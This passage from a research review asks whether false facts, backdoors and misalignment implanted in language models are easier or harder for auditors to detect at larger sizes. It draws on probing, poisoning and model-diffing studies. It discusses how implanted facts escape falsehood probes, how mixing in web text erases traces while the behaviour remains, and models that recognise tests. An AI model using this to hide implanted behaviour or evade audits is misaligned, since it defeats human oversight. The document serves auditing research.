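Testing the probe on statements outside its training set solves most of the problem, because a probe trained on random labels will get about half of those statements right at any width. But the choice of test statements matters. If the same countries appear in both the training and test statements, for example, the probe may do well by recognizing countries.

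Control labels can show how much word recognition contributes to a truth probe's higher accuracy in larger models. The tester gives each country an arbitrary label, the same in every sentence, and trains a probe to predict it. If this is also easier in larger models, word recognition may explain part of the improvement on truth. A fair comparison across sizes uses accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Projecting all the models' activations down to the same number of dimensions would also help by removing the difference in width.

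Marks and Tegmark's results largely pass the test, although they did not use arbitrary labels. A probe trained on number comparisons cannot classify Spanish translations by remembering number words. They also chose the countries in false statements so that statements ending in "China", for example, were not unusually likely to be true. However, their result covers only one model family at three sizes, and it cannot separate truth from related ideas such as what people commonly believe.

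### Emotion, tests and facts in the prompt

Teo and colleagues probed the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. They tested their probes on emotions left out of training, so Cover's argument doesn't undermine their finding of better accuracy above 2,000 dimensions either. The study's weakness is that its models come from different families and differ in training data as well as width, so the jump at 2,000 dimensions might just reflect how well the models were trained.

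Teo and colleagues also derived a bound on how well a linear probe can fit random labels. The bound grows as √(D/N) for D dimensions and N labeled examples, so it doubles when width goes from 2,048 to 8,192 if N stays the same. They use it to argue that concepts should be harder to separate in fewer dimensions. But a probe that can fit random labels more easily is also more likely to overfit, so the bound does not explain why wider models did better on emotions the probe had never seen.

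In their plots of the last layer, positive and negative emotions formed distinct clusters only in models more than 3,000 dimensions wide. But the plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, so narrower models may separate the emotions in directions not plotted. When Teo and colleagues plotted harmful and harmless requests in Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, the two groups overlapped along two directions but separated when the plot included a third.

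Another experiment by Teo and colleagues suggests that a small model can have a usable direction. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which is less than 1,000 dimensions wide, harmful and harmless requests separated less clearly than in Llama 2 7B. When the researchers steered the small model using the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request, it refused 91% of harmless requests and only 1% of harmful ones. The direction was present despite the weak separation, as with truth in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

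Comparisons within a model family are more informative. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. It covered several sizes in each of four families, including Phi-3, Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The signal grew with size in all four families, and size mattered more than family.

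The two standard GPT-OSS models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, are both 2,880 dimensions wide, so width can't explain any stronger signal in the larger one. But the probes may be detecting format rather than awareness. Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, and a larger model may represent that difference more clearly. A convincing test would use prompts whose format doesn't indicate their purpose, much as Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from likelihood.

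*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could read a pairing that the prompt had set up and then asked about. In fully trained Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe did no better, or barely better, than guessing among the items in the prompt. It did clearly better in models with 1 billion parameters or more, but among these its accuracy levelled off, staying between 0.65 and 0.71. The study probed a fixed middle layer in each model, so it may have missed an improvement in other layers.

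These results may fit together if models learn each concept at a certain size and it stays about equally readable in larger models. Reading a pairing from the prompt seems to need about a billion parameters, and a general notion of truth seems to need more than 7 billion, at least in LLaMA-2. If this explanation is right, a probe might separate the cake fact about equally well in all models that have learned it equally well. The steady rise for evaluation awareness fits this explanation less well.

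### Why concepts might form lines at all

Theories of linear structure could be used to predict whether it should grow with model size. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear structure to next-word prediction. In their simplified model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal but not their gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

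The model gives each text a vector f and each word a vector g, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(f·g). Let g₁ and g₀ be the vectors of two words that differ only in gender. The ratio of the two words' probabilities depends only on f·(g₁ − g₀). If a text makes clear that the person is male, training has to push the probability of the female word toward zero relative to the male one, so it keeps increasing the magnitude of this product.

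Jiang and colleagues proved, for a simplified part of this task, that gradient descent produces linear structure, meaning that a concept such as gender has its own direction. It does this by turning the differences g₁ − g₀ toward one common direction, so that "king" minus "queen" ends up nearly parallel to "man" minus "woman".

The proof assumes that the vectors start at right angles. Random vectors come close to this when there are many dimensions, but the simulations suggest the assumption is unnecessary. With three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, the differences between word vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 or more. Using fewer dimensions lowered the alignment only slightly. Jiang and colleagues also tested a real language model, LLaMA-2, but only at the 7B size.

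So this theory gives little reason to expect width to have a strong effect. Width could still have an indirect effect, because alignment in the simulations rose as prediction error fell, and larger models usually reach lower error.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives a more specific explanation of why models learn to represent truth. False statements tend to occur together. Annotators labeled event mentions in a collection of news articles, and about 2% of the mentions they were certain about were false, but two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

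The study uses a one-layer network to show how this could work. The network learns to retrieve the correct attribute for each subject, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. When it reads a statement, it combines the vectors for the retrieved attribute and the attribute in the text. If the attributes match, parts of the vectors cancel and the result is shorter. The network then scales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in position that a linear probe can detect. The study proves that no linear probe can separate true from false in this network without the rescaling step.

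In the idealized case, the study's formula for the gap between true and false statements contains the strength of the retrieval and matching but not the network's width. In trained networks, the length of training mattered. One network memorized its facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500.

The same order appeared more gradually in Pythia-6.9B. After 3,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model completed 24% of the test facts correctly and a truth probe had an AUROC of 0.59. By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The study found no sign that the rescaling step creates the separation in this larger model, so the mechanism may be different.

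### Models trained to use labeled concepts

Guide Labs ran a much larger comparison of sizes, though on unusual models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept module between a model's last layer and its output. The module rewrites each activation as a sum of labeled concepts, an unlabeled part and a small remainder. They trained conventional and diffusion-based versions at four computing budgets, with four to six model sizes at each.

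The study measured how well the module identified concepts in new text, how independent the labeled and unlabeled parts were, how much of the output passed through the module, and whether the words that a concept promotes match its label. All four measures improved with computing power. This does not isolate the effect of model size, because more computing power can mean a larger model, more training text or both. The fitted curves also explained only 49 to 75% of the variation between models.

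A language model rated how well the words matched the labels on a scale from 1 to 5. This match is the best evidence of the four because the training objective does not reward it directly, but the models were still trained on labeled concepts.

Madsen and colleagues used the same concept library for every model, so the module's share of the parameters fell from about 89% at 10 million parameters to about 4% at 8 billion. Yet the share of the output that passed through the module rose over their range of computing budgets. This bears on the dilution expectation because a component can take up less of a model and have more influence on what the model writes, at least when training encourages it.

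### From natural concepts to an implanted one

Truth and emotion appear throughout a model's training set, while all the cake documents together would fill only about ten of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. After its first 512 steps, Pythia-6.9B could not complete any of the test facts. A finished model learns much faster than Pythia did in those early steps when the documents repeat one claim, but its activations have little time to reorganize around that claim.

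A finished model may not need to learn new concepts from documents that give a false cake-baking temperature of 450°F, because it already represents cakes, temperatures and truth. If it judges truth by comparing what it remembers with what it reads, as in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, it should start to represent 450°F as true as soon as it has memorized that temperature. The documents themselves are unlikely to teach the model to distinguish true from false, since they always give the false temperature. In the study's fully trained networks, no truth direction formed when every training example was true.

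This possibility complicates the expectation that cleaner representations make implanted content easier to find. If a larger model has a cleaner direction for truth and has fully integrated the cake fact, the direction will place the fact more firmly among true statements, so a probe for falsehoods would be less likely to flag it. If the model has only memorized the sentence, the probe may still classify the claim as false. The studies of natural concepts can't distinguish these cases, though probes applied to implanted facts can.

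The LLaMA-2 plots also do not show what kind of concept becomes clearer with size. The 70-billion-parameter model had a truth direction that worked for both "larger than" and "smaller than". Truth applies to many statements, while a claim that cakes bake at 450°F is much narrower. Such a claim may be more like the word "eighty", which shaped the 7-billion-parameter model's plot, whereas truth shaped the plots of the larger models. If implanted facts behave like that word, the experiment that best supports the cleaner-representation expectation would suggest that they become less conspicuous as models grow.

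## Whether implanted content takes hold and blends in at different sizes

If auditors find the cake fact more often in a larger model, that model may simply have learned it more firmly. How the model represents the fact also matters, because a method that looks for falsehoods will miss one that the model represents like its true knowledge. Slocum and colleagues studied both how firmly models learn implanted facts and how they represent them, but varied model size only for the first question.

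### Four classes of false fact

Slocum's team implanted 24 false facts, one per model, and grouped them by how plausible a model should find them before training.

| Class | Example | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | 5 |
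| After cutoff | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | 5 |

A model's cutoff is the date its training text ends. A before-cutoff fact contradicts news that is probably in that text, while an after-cutoff fact contradicts nothing in it. The cake fact counts as egregious, partly because the full version also has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

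Plausible facts took hold more easily. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by giving the unmodified model multiple-choice questions and recording how much probability it put on the false answers. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of belief.

Most facts took hold with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but egregious ones kept benefiting from more documents and also needed variety. When the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones, belief in the plausible facts held up, but belief in one egregious fact, about a code comment that reviewers supposedly skip, fell from 80% to 50%.

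The number of trainable weights mattered less than one might infer from these figures. The rank-1 adapter that implanted facts well after ten passes was 0.02% of the size of a square weight matrix at width 8,192. A fact can therefore strongly affect behavior while taking up almost none of the model, although the rank-1 experiment measured only belief, not how easily an auditor could find the fact.

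### Belief from 1 to 72 billion parameters

For the size test, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. The researchers measured belief in three ways:

- In the open-ended test, the model answered a question about the subject, and another language model judged whether the answer fitted the false version or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous answers.
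- In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between the two versions.
- In the comparison test, the model read long descriptions of a world where the fact is true and a world where it is false, and reasoned about which was more likely.

Scores on the open-ended test were roughly flat across sizes because they were already near the maximum. On the other two tests, larger models favored the false version more often. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. They found the same upward trend in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, where the full GPT-4.1 model showed the strongest belief.

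The upward trend may be partly due to how the researchers developed their method. They refined it on Llama 3 70B, which then scored highest of the open models. Gemma 3 models, and Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned off, sometimes scored about 20% lower on the two harder tests. The size test also excluded facts dated after the models' training cutoff and was based only on what the models wrote.

The flat scores could mislead researchers who compare auditing success at equal implantation strength. They might adjust the training until a small and a large model recommend 450°F equally often. If both rates are near the maximum, the larger model could still favor 450°F more strongly when choosing between 450°F and 350°F.

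Adjusting the number of documents creates another problem. Slocum's team found that cutting the documents from 40,000 to 8,000 made models much less likely to bring up the implanted subject, but also weakened belief. If a larger model needs fewer documents to reach the same belief, it may mention cakes less often because it saw fewer documents about them. Auditors would then find the fact less often, as dilution would predict, but the cause would be the smaller number of documents.

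*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* suggests that belief might also become harder to implant in more capable models, because they have stronger prior knowledge and may be better at noticing conflicts with it. The study trained models to accept any fact placed in a special tag in the prompt. After training on 4,000 facts, Qwen3-8B acted on new facts without mentioning the prompt in about 76% of its responses, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in at most 20%. The larger model usually went along with the fact but said that it came from the prompt. However, the models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference, and the result may not carry over to ordinary SDF, which gives a model no prompt to cite.

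Recognizing that a document is fake does not seem to protect a model from learning its contents. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents for most facts as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious facts.

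### Whether acting on a fact means believing it

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether researchers can know what a fine-tuned model believes. To test a lie detector, they needed models whose beliefs they could be sure of. They had hoped SDF would produce such models but concluded that it does not, because checking whether SDF worked takes the same kind of evidence as checking any other belief of a language model.

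On their account, a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F to the extent that assuming this belief helps predict what the model does. This definition is harder to apply to a language model than to an animal. Researchers can assume that a dog wants food and infer what it believes from where it looks, but they do not know what a language model wants, if anything. Language models also readily play roles, and a change of context can change what they appear to believe.

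Whether a false fact had taken hold in one of Slocum's models depends on the test. After training on a false inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

Role-playing is unlikely to explain all the results. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on the open-ended and multiple-choice tests. But it did poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. SDF models mostly kept their plausible false beliefs under similar instructions. They also trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they removed the instruction, those models no longer held the false belief.

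Size could still affect how often a model gives an answer because it seems expected. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the prompts in a benchmark of AI honesty looked like real use. Larger and newer models generally rated them as less realistic. A larger cake model might likewise recognize a question about ovens as a test and give the answer its training seems to call for, which would raise its belief score.

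The problem gets worse if researchers train a model to hide a belief, because the model then suppresses answers that would confirm it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect other behavior. For example, a model that conceals its belief about a user's gender may still reveal it in how it addresses the user.

### Testing whether implanted facts look true

Probes offer evidence that does not depend on a model's output. For their standard test, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on 200 true and false statements that assigned real things to categories, such as company, artist or plant. They used activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, at the last token of each statement. The probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

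The researchers then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, pairing each question once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted how often the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. It made both errors most of the time for most facts, and the main exceptions were the most egregious falsehoods. By this measure, training had also made the true version look false.

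This test is fairly easy to pass. Models given the false fact only in a prompt also passed it for most facts, although they often abandoned the fact when challenged. The probes were less reliable on statements written as conversation, where they often gave wrong results even on the unmodified model.

The adversarial test was stricter. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on layer-15 activations to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognizing what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

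The probe caught most of the false facts but none of the after-cutoff facts, and it missed three of the five before-cutoff facts. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training set, the probe could use traces of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood. It then caught more, but not all, of the before-cutoff facts and still none of the after-cutoff facts.

To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues compared a similar probe with features from a sparse autoencoder. Some matching features responded to false claims or conspiracy theories, and others to hypothetical situations, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light. Another group responded to normal or conventional things. The synthetic documents often presented their claims as surprising, so the probe may have detected this style rather than disbelief.

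The researchers call the facts that escaped detection "linearly indiscriminable" from true ones, but the test shows only that a general direction for falsehood, learned from other subjects, failed to separate them. With 4,096 dimensions available, a probe trained directly on labeled statements about one of those facts could probably do so. The failure matters for auditing because an auditor who does not know what the implanted fact is would have to rely on such a general direction.

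The adversarial test covered only one model size. The researchers justified using a small model on the grounds that belief stays constant or rises with size, but that finding came from the models' behavior. The two probe tests also differed in more than size, because the 8B model contained 40 implanted facts and its training included no ordinary web pages. These results don't show whether an adversarial probe would miss more or fewer facts in a 70B model.

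### How a clean representation could hide a fact

The adversarial probe may have missed those plausible false claims because a clean representation of truth made them harder to detect rather than easier. If so, such claims could be even harder to detect in a larger model with a cleaner direction for truth, which neither expectation predicts.

Another measurement in a small model fits this idea. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and applied a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. The study counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten at each layer. The unmodified model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. Models that had learned a false fact through SDF averaged 0.006 for that fact, but 0.324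 for false facts implanted in other models. Each model seemed to have stopped treating its own implanted fact as false while still recognizing other falsehoods.

Implanted claims that are false because of events after the model's training cutoff may blend in at any model size, since nothing the model learned earlier conflicts with them. An auditor could find such a claim by getting the model to state it and then checking it against the news, but a search for internal signs of disbelief would probably fail even in a very large model.

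In the 8B model, however, the adversarial probe could generally distinguish implausible ("egregious") facts from true ones, and a larger model might separate them even more clearly because it has learned more that contradicts them. Plausibility therefore depends on the model. A model with 1 billion parameters may have learned too little chemistry for it to conflict with a claim that concrete absorbs methane, while one with 70 billion may have learned enough to represent the claim differently from a true one.

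If this explanation is right, the effect of model size should depend on the kind of fact. After-cutoff facts would be no easier to find with a probe for falsehood in larger models, but egregious facts might be. Subtle facts could become easier or harder to find, because a larger model has more knowledge that conflicts with them but may also learn the false version more firmly. An experiment that used only the cake fact would not show these differences.

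SDF can also leave traces unrelated to whether a model treats the fact as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The unmodified Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average 0.8% probability of being real. Across 25 models that had each learned one false fact through SDF, that average rose to 34.3%, while the probability they gave to real things barely changed.

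An auditor could ask such questions without knowing what the implanted fact was. Unusual credulity would suggest that somebody had trained the model on false documents, but it would not reveal that the implanted fact was about ovens. The study measured this effect only in an 8B model. A larger model might resist the effect because it knows more real minerals and rivers, or it might become just as credulous.

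### The same poisoned documents in larger models

Data poisoning experiments directly test a simple version of the dilution expectation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added harmful documents to the text used to train new models from scratch. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the model should write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

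The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model therefore saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three training runs for each setting.

Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size, but poisoning with 100 did not. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had clearly deteriorated, and every model poisoned with at least 250 documents exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

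Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results count against the idea that a fixed set of documents has less effect in a larger model because it makes up a smaller share of the training data. They are much weaker evidence about whether an auditor would notice the backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiment, models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly altered. An auditor with black-box access would have to guess the trigger phrase, which may be about equally hard at any model size. Souly and colleagues left methods for detecting backdoors to future work.

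Extra clean text might make a backdoor less visible in a model's activations without weakening its effect, much as web pages made the cake fact less prominent. The poisoning experiments did not examine activations.

A backdoor may also weaken after it has taken hold. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German gradually became less reliable. They note that *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, although that study did not add them during pretraining. If backdoors persisted better in a larger model, an auditor would have more behavior to find, but only if the auditor could trigger it.

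It is also unclear how closely backdoors resemble false beliefs. Smith and colleagues ask whether the *Sleeper Agents* models deceive people strategically or simply respond to a trigger by reflex. A reflex need not be connected to what the model knows about the world, whereas a well-implanted cake fact affects what the model says about safety rules, recipes and maintenance budgets. The small number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish is therefore a poor guide to how many it needs to learn a belief.

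### When narrow training spreads

Some implanted behavior becomes visible because it spreads beyond the training task. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested how this spread depends on adapter rank and model size in the Qwen2.5 family.

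In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate of broad misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every adapter rank from 1 to 64. At 32 billion, it peaked with a rank-1 adapter and fell close to zero as the rank increased. The study concludes that the effect appears abruptly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is probably not a general threshold, because in 2025 Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

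Broad misalignment should be fairly easy to notice because it can appear in almost any conversation, while an auditor who never asks for code will not see insecure code. The 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter might therefore be easier to catch than the smaller models. The larger model generalized more widely from its training, which is enough to explain this without dilution or a cleaner representation. But the same model with a rank-64 adapter showed almost no broad misalignment, so the researchers' choice of rank affected what an auditor could see as much as model size did.

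## Traces found by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Model diffing tests how conspicuous implanted content is more directly than probes do, because it needs no labels and no prior knowledge of the content's topic. Researchers have tried it on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but they have seldom implanted the same content in two sizes of the same model.

### How the Activation Difference Lens works

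The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, starts with the averages over 10,000 web texts described earlier. Minder and colleagues take the activations from the residual stream at the middle layer. This gives five averaged vectors, one for each of the first five token positions.

A reader can't interpret a list of a few thousand numbers, so the next step is to turn the vectors into words. The logit lens treats a vector as if it had come out of the last layer and computes which tokens the model would then predict. Patchscope uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", ending in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with the averaged difference, and the model continues the pattern with a word for whatever the vector resembles. In the 1-billion-parameter cake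 model, the top answer was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%.

ADL also steers the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it answers everyday requests. Minder and colleagues used the highest strength at which the replies still made sense. When they asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

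For Patchscope and steering, the researchers rescale the averaged difference to the length of a typical activation, then search for the best multiple. The logit lens also rescales the vector. This weakens the dilution argument based on the difference's share of the activations. A shift of 11% of an activation's length produces much the same words as a shift of 22%, as long as both averages point in the right direction. Under the noise model described earlier, whether they do depends on how much the difference varies from text to text.

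Finally, an investigator agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, tries to work out what the training was about without any hint about the subject. It receives the top 20 tokens from each decoder at each position, along with a steered and an unsteered reply to each of 20 requests. It can also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model grades the agent's report on the five-point scale mentioned earlier, where naming the topic of a false fact earns only a 2.

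### How often the agents succeeded

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms. They compared it with a black-box agent that saw only the models' normal replies to the same requests but could ask up to ten times as many questions. They also repeated the test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent that does not reason before answering.

| Agent | ADL results | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
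|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The weaker agent did worse than GPT-5 when it could only talk to the models, but it did at least as well with ADL, so reading the traces does not seem to take much skill. With ADL and five prompts, GPT-5 got the general subject right for 30 of the 33 models but reached a grade of 4 for only about 10. Finding the subject is important, but an agent that reports "this model was trained on technical baking advice" may still have missed that the model recommends 450°F.

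### Comparing model sizes

More than half of the 33 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

| Original model | Parameters | Implanted content | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | False facts | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | False facts | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | False facts, secret words | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Harmful advice, love of cats | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Harmful advice | 3 |
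| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | Secret words | 3 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | False facts | 5 |

The models with secret words hint at a word but never state it. The model that prefers cats learned that preference from sequences of numbers. The study's text sometimes gives the Llama 3.2 model's size as 8B, but the appendix gives it as 1B, and Meta released no 8B Llama 3.2.

A plot of grades against model size would be misleading because the type of implanted content also varies with size in this set. None of the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters has an implanted false fact, and none of the smaller ones gives harmful advice. Minder and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates separate effects for the audited model, the type of content, access to ADL, the number of prompts, the agent and the grader. Access to ADL raised grades the most. Most of the estimated effects for the audited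 models had intervals that included zero, and only Gemma 2 9B had credibly, though modestly, lower grades.

Gemma 2 9B was harder to audit than the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, but this is weak evidence for dilution because the models come from different families. Gemma appears only with secret words, and Qwen is the only other model with secret words, so the estimate mostly reflects a comparison between the two.

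The other estimates are only weak evidence that size makes no difference. The largest model contributed only five facts, and a later section considers how many are needed for such a comparison. The statistical model also combines agents with and without ADL into a single estimate for each audited model. If false facts were easier to find by conversation in larger models but harder to find with ADL, the two effects could cancel out.

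The best comparison within a family is between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B, which learned the same five facts. They are 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions wide, so the fixed-length shift in the earlier illustration would fall from 22% to 14% of an activation's length. The traces were still readable in the larger model. With ADL and five prompts, GPT-5 Chat missed the subject of only one of the 33 model organisms, so it must have identified at least four of the five facts' subjects in each of these two models. The test was too easy at both sizes to show which model's traces are easier to read.

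Grades for specific claims leave more room for a difference between the two Qwen3 models, but the study does not compare them directly. The researchers also did not match how firmly the two models held the facts. Slocum and colleagues found that belief often rises with model size, which could hide some dilution. Minder and colleagues also left out Qwen3 32B when they checked their ratings of the decoded tokens with other grading models.

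Some of their design choices may also suit small models better. They tested layers other than the middle one only in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the last layer gave the most relevant words and the middle layer gave the best steering. If the clearest trace lies at a different depth in a larger model, always reading the middle layer would underestimate that trace. But larger models generally stayed coherent under stronger steering, so an auditor may be able to steer them more strongly.

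### Why unrelated text gives the content away

A model fine-tuned on synthetic documents about baking cakes shows traces of that training even on web pages about football or tax law. Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. All 40,000 training documents are about baking, so a model that favors baking words on every text, from the first token on, predicts each document slightly better. The training data contain no other texts on which this bias would make its predictions worse.

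They tested the idea by undoing part of the training. Let u be the averaged difference, scaled to length 1. While the fine-tuned model reads a text, they replace each of its activations h_ft with

h_ft − u(u · (h_ft − h_orig)),

where h_orig is the original model's activation on the same token. This reverses the change along u and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the overfitting account is right, the model should then get worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

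The researchers ran this test on three facts in each of Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. All three models got worse on the synthetic documents. Llama and Qwen improved on ordinary text, but Gemma got slightly worse. Gemma also got worse when the researchers reversed the change along unrelated directions. They attribute this to how far fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations overall.

The strength of the trace depended little on how many weights the training could change. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the same three models instead of training an adapter, the traces were only slightly stronger. An adapter makes up a few percent of a model, so this is evidence, at least in small models, against the expectation that implanted content is diluted when it takes up a smaller share of the weights.

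If the account also holds for larger models, training only on cake texts should leave a trace in a model of any size. A larger model may be better at telling baking texts from others, but training only on baking texts would not teach it to limit baking words to those texts. Adding ordinary text could. A larger model might then learn this limit more quickly, and its traces might fade faster than a small model's. No experiment has tested this.

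### What happens when researchers add ordinary text

Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. They measured belief by averaging results from the three tests that Slocum and colleagues used.

Adding even the smallest number of web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000 web texts, steering had almost no effect beyond the usual level in any of the three models, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Belief in the implanted content also fell, but only slightly in the Qwen and Gemma models. In Llama 3.2 1B, belief fell more, and the traces vanished with only 4,000 web texts.

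Using fewer synthetic documents also reduced the traces, but it made the model believe the implanted content less. The researchers also tried removing the five averaged directions from the model's activations throughout training. This helped only a little, and the agent did worse on only one of the three models.

The experiments that mixed web text with false facts used only models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. This is a serious gap because the cake models in *Believe It or Not* were normally trained on equal numbers of documents and web pages. The 91% success rate comes from models trained without web text, and nobody has reported how ADL's performance on models trained with the mixture changes between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

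Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary chat conversations into the training of models that give harmful advice. The traces weakened, but the agent with ADL still earned better grades than a black-box agent with 50 prompts, and the models remained misaligned. Their other models with harmful advice had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The result does not show that traces survive mixing better in larger models, because differences in the implanted content or the added text could also explain it.

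Broader training leaves even fewer traces. ADL found no clear trace of chat training when the researchers compared three base models (1 to 8 billion parameters) with their developers' chat versions. It found weak traces in 3-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. Agents that saw only the ADL results for these models did better than agents that could also ask five questions, because the latter often abandoned a correct first guess after questioning.

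An auditor may not have the exact model that came before the fine-tuning. To simulate this, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models they were built from, so the difference also included all of the chat training. Agents identified false facts roughly as well as they did with the exact original, although the traces were fainter. This test also used only small models trained without mixed-in text.

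A developer could also hide content deliberately, since training can remove the traces on ordinary text while the behavior remains.

### Comparing predictions instead of activations

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' predictions. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, Diff Mining subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

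This comparison picks up changes that nobody would notice in the model's replies. Suppose training raises the probability of "cake" in the middle of a football report from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Its score rises by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. If few other tokens rose that much, "cake" appears on the list.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of a Qwen3 1.7B cake model whose training data ranged from no web text to twice as much web text as synthetic documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio and led to better grades from the investigator agent. They used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope, so Diff Mining's advantage over the full method may be smaller. Mixing in web text had made the traces that ADL lost too faint to find in averaged activations,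 but some were still visible in Diff Mining's scores.

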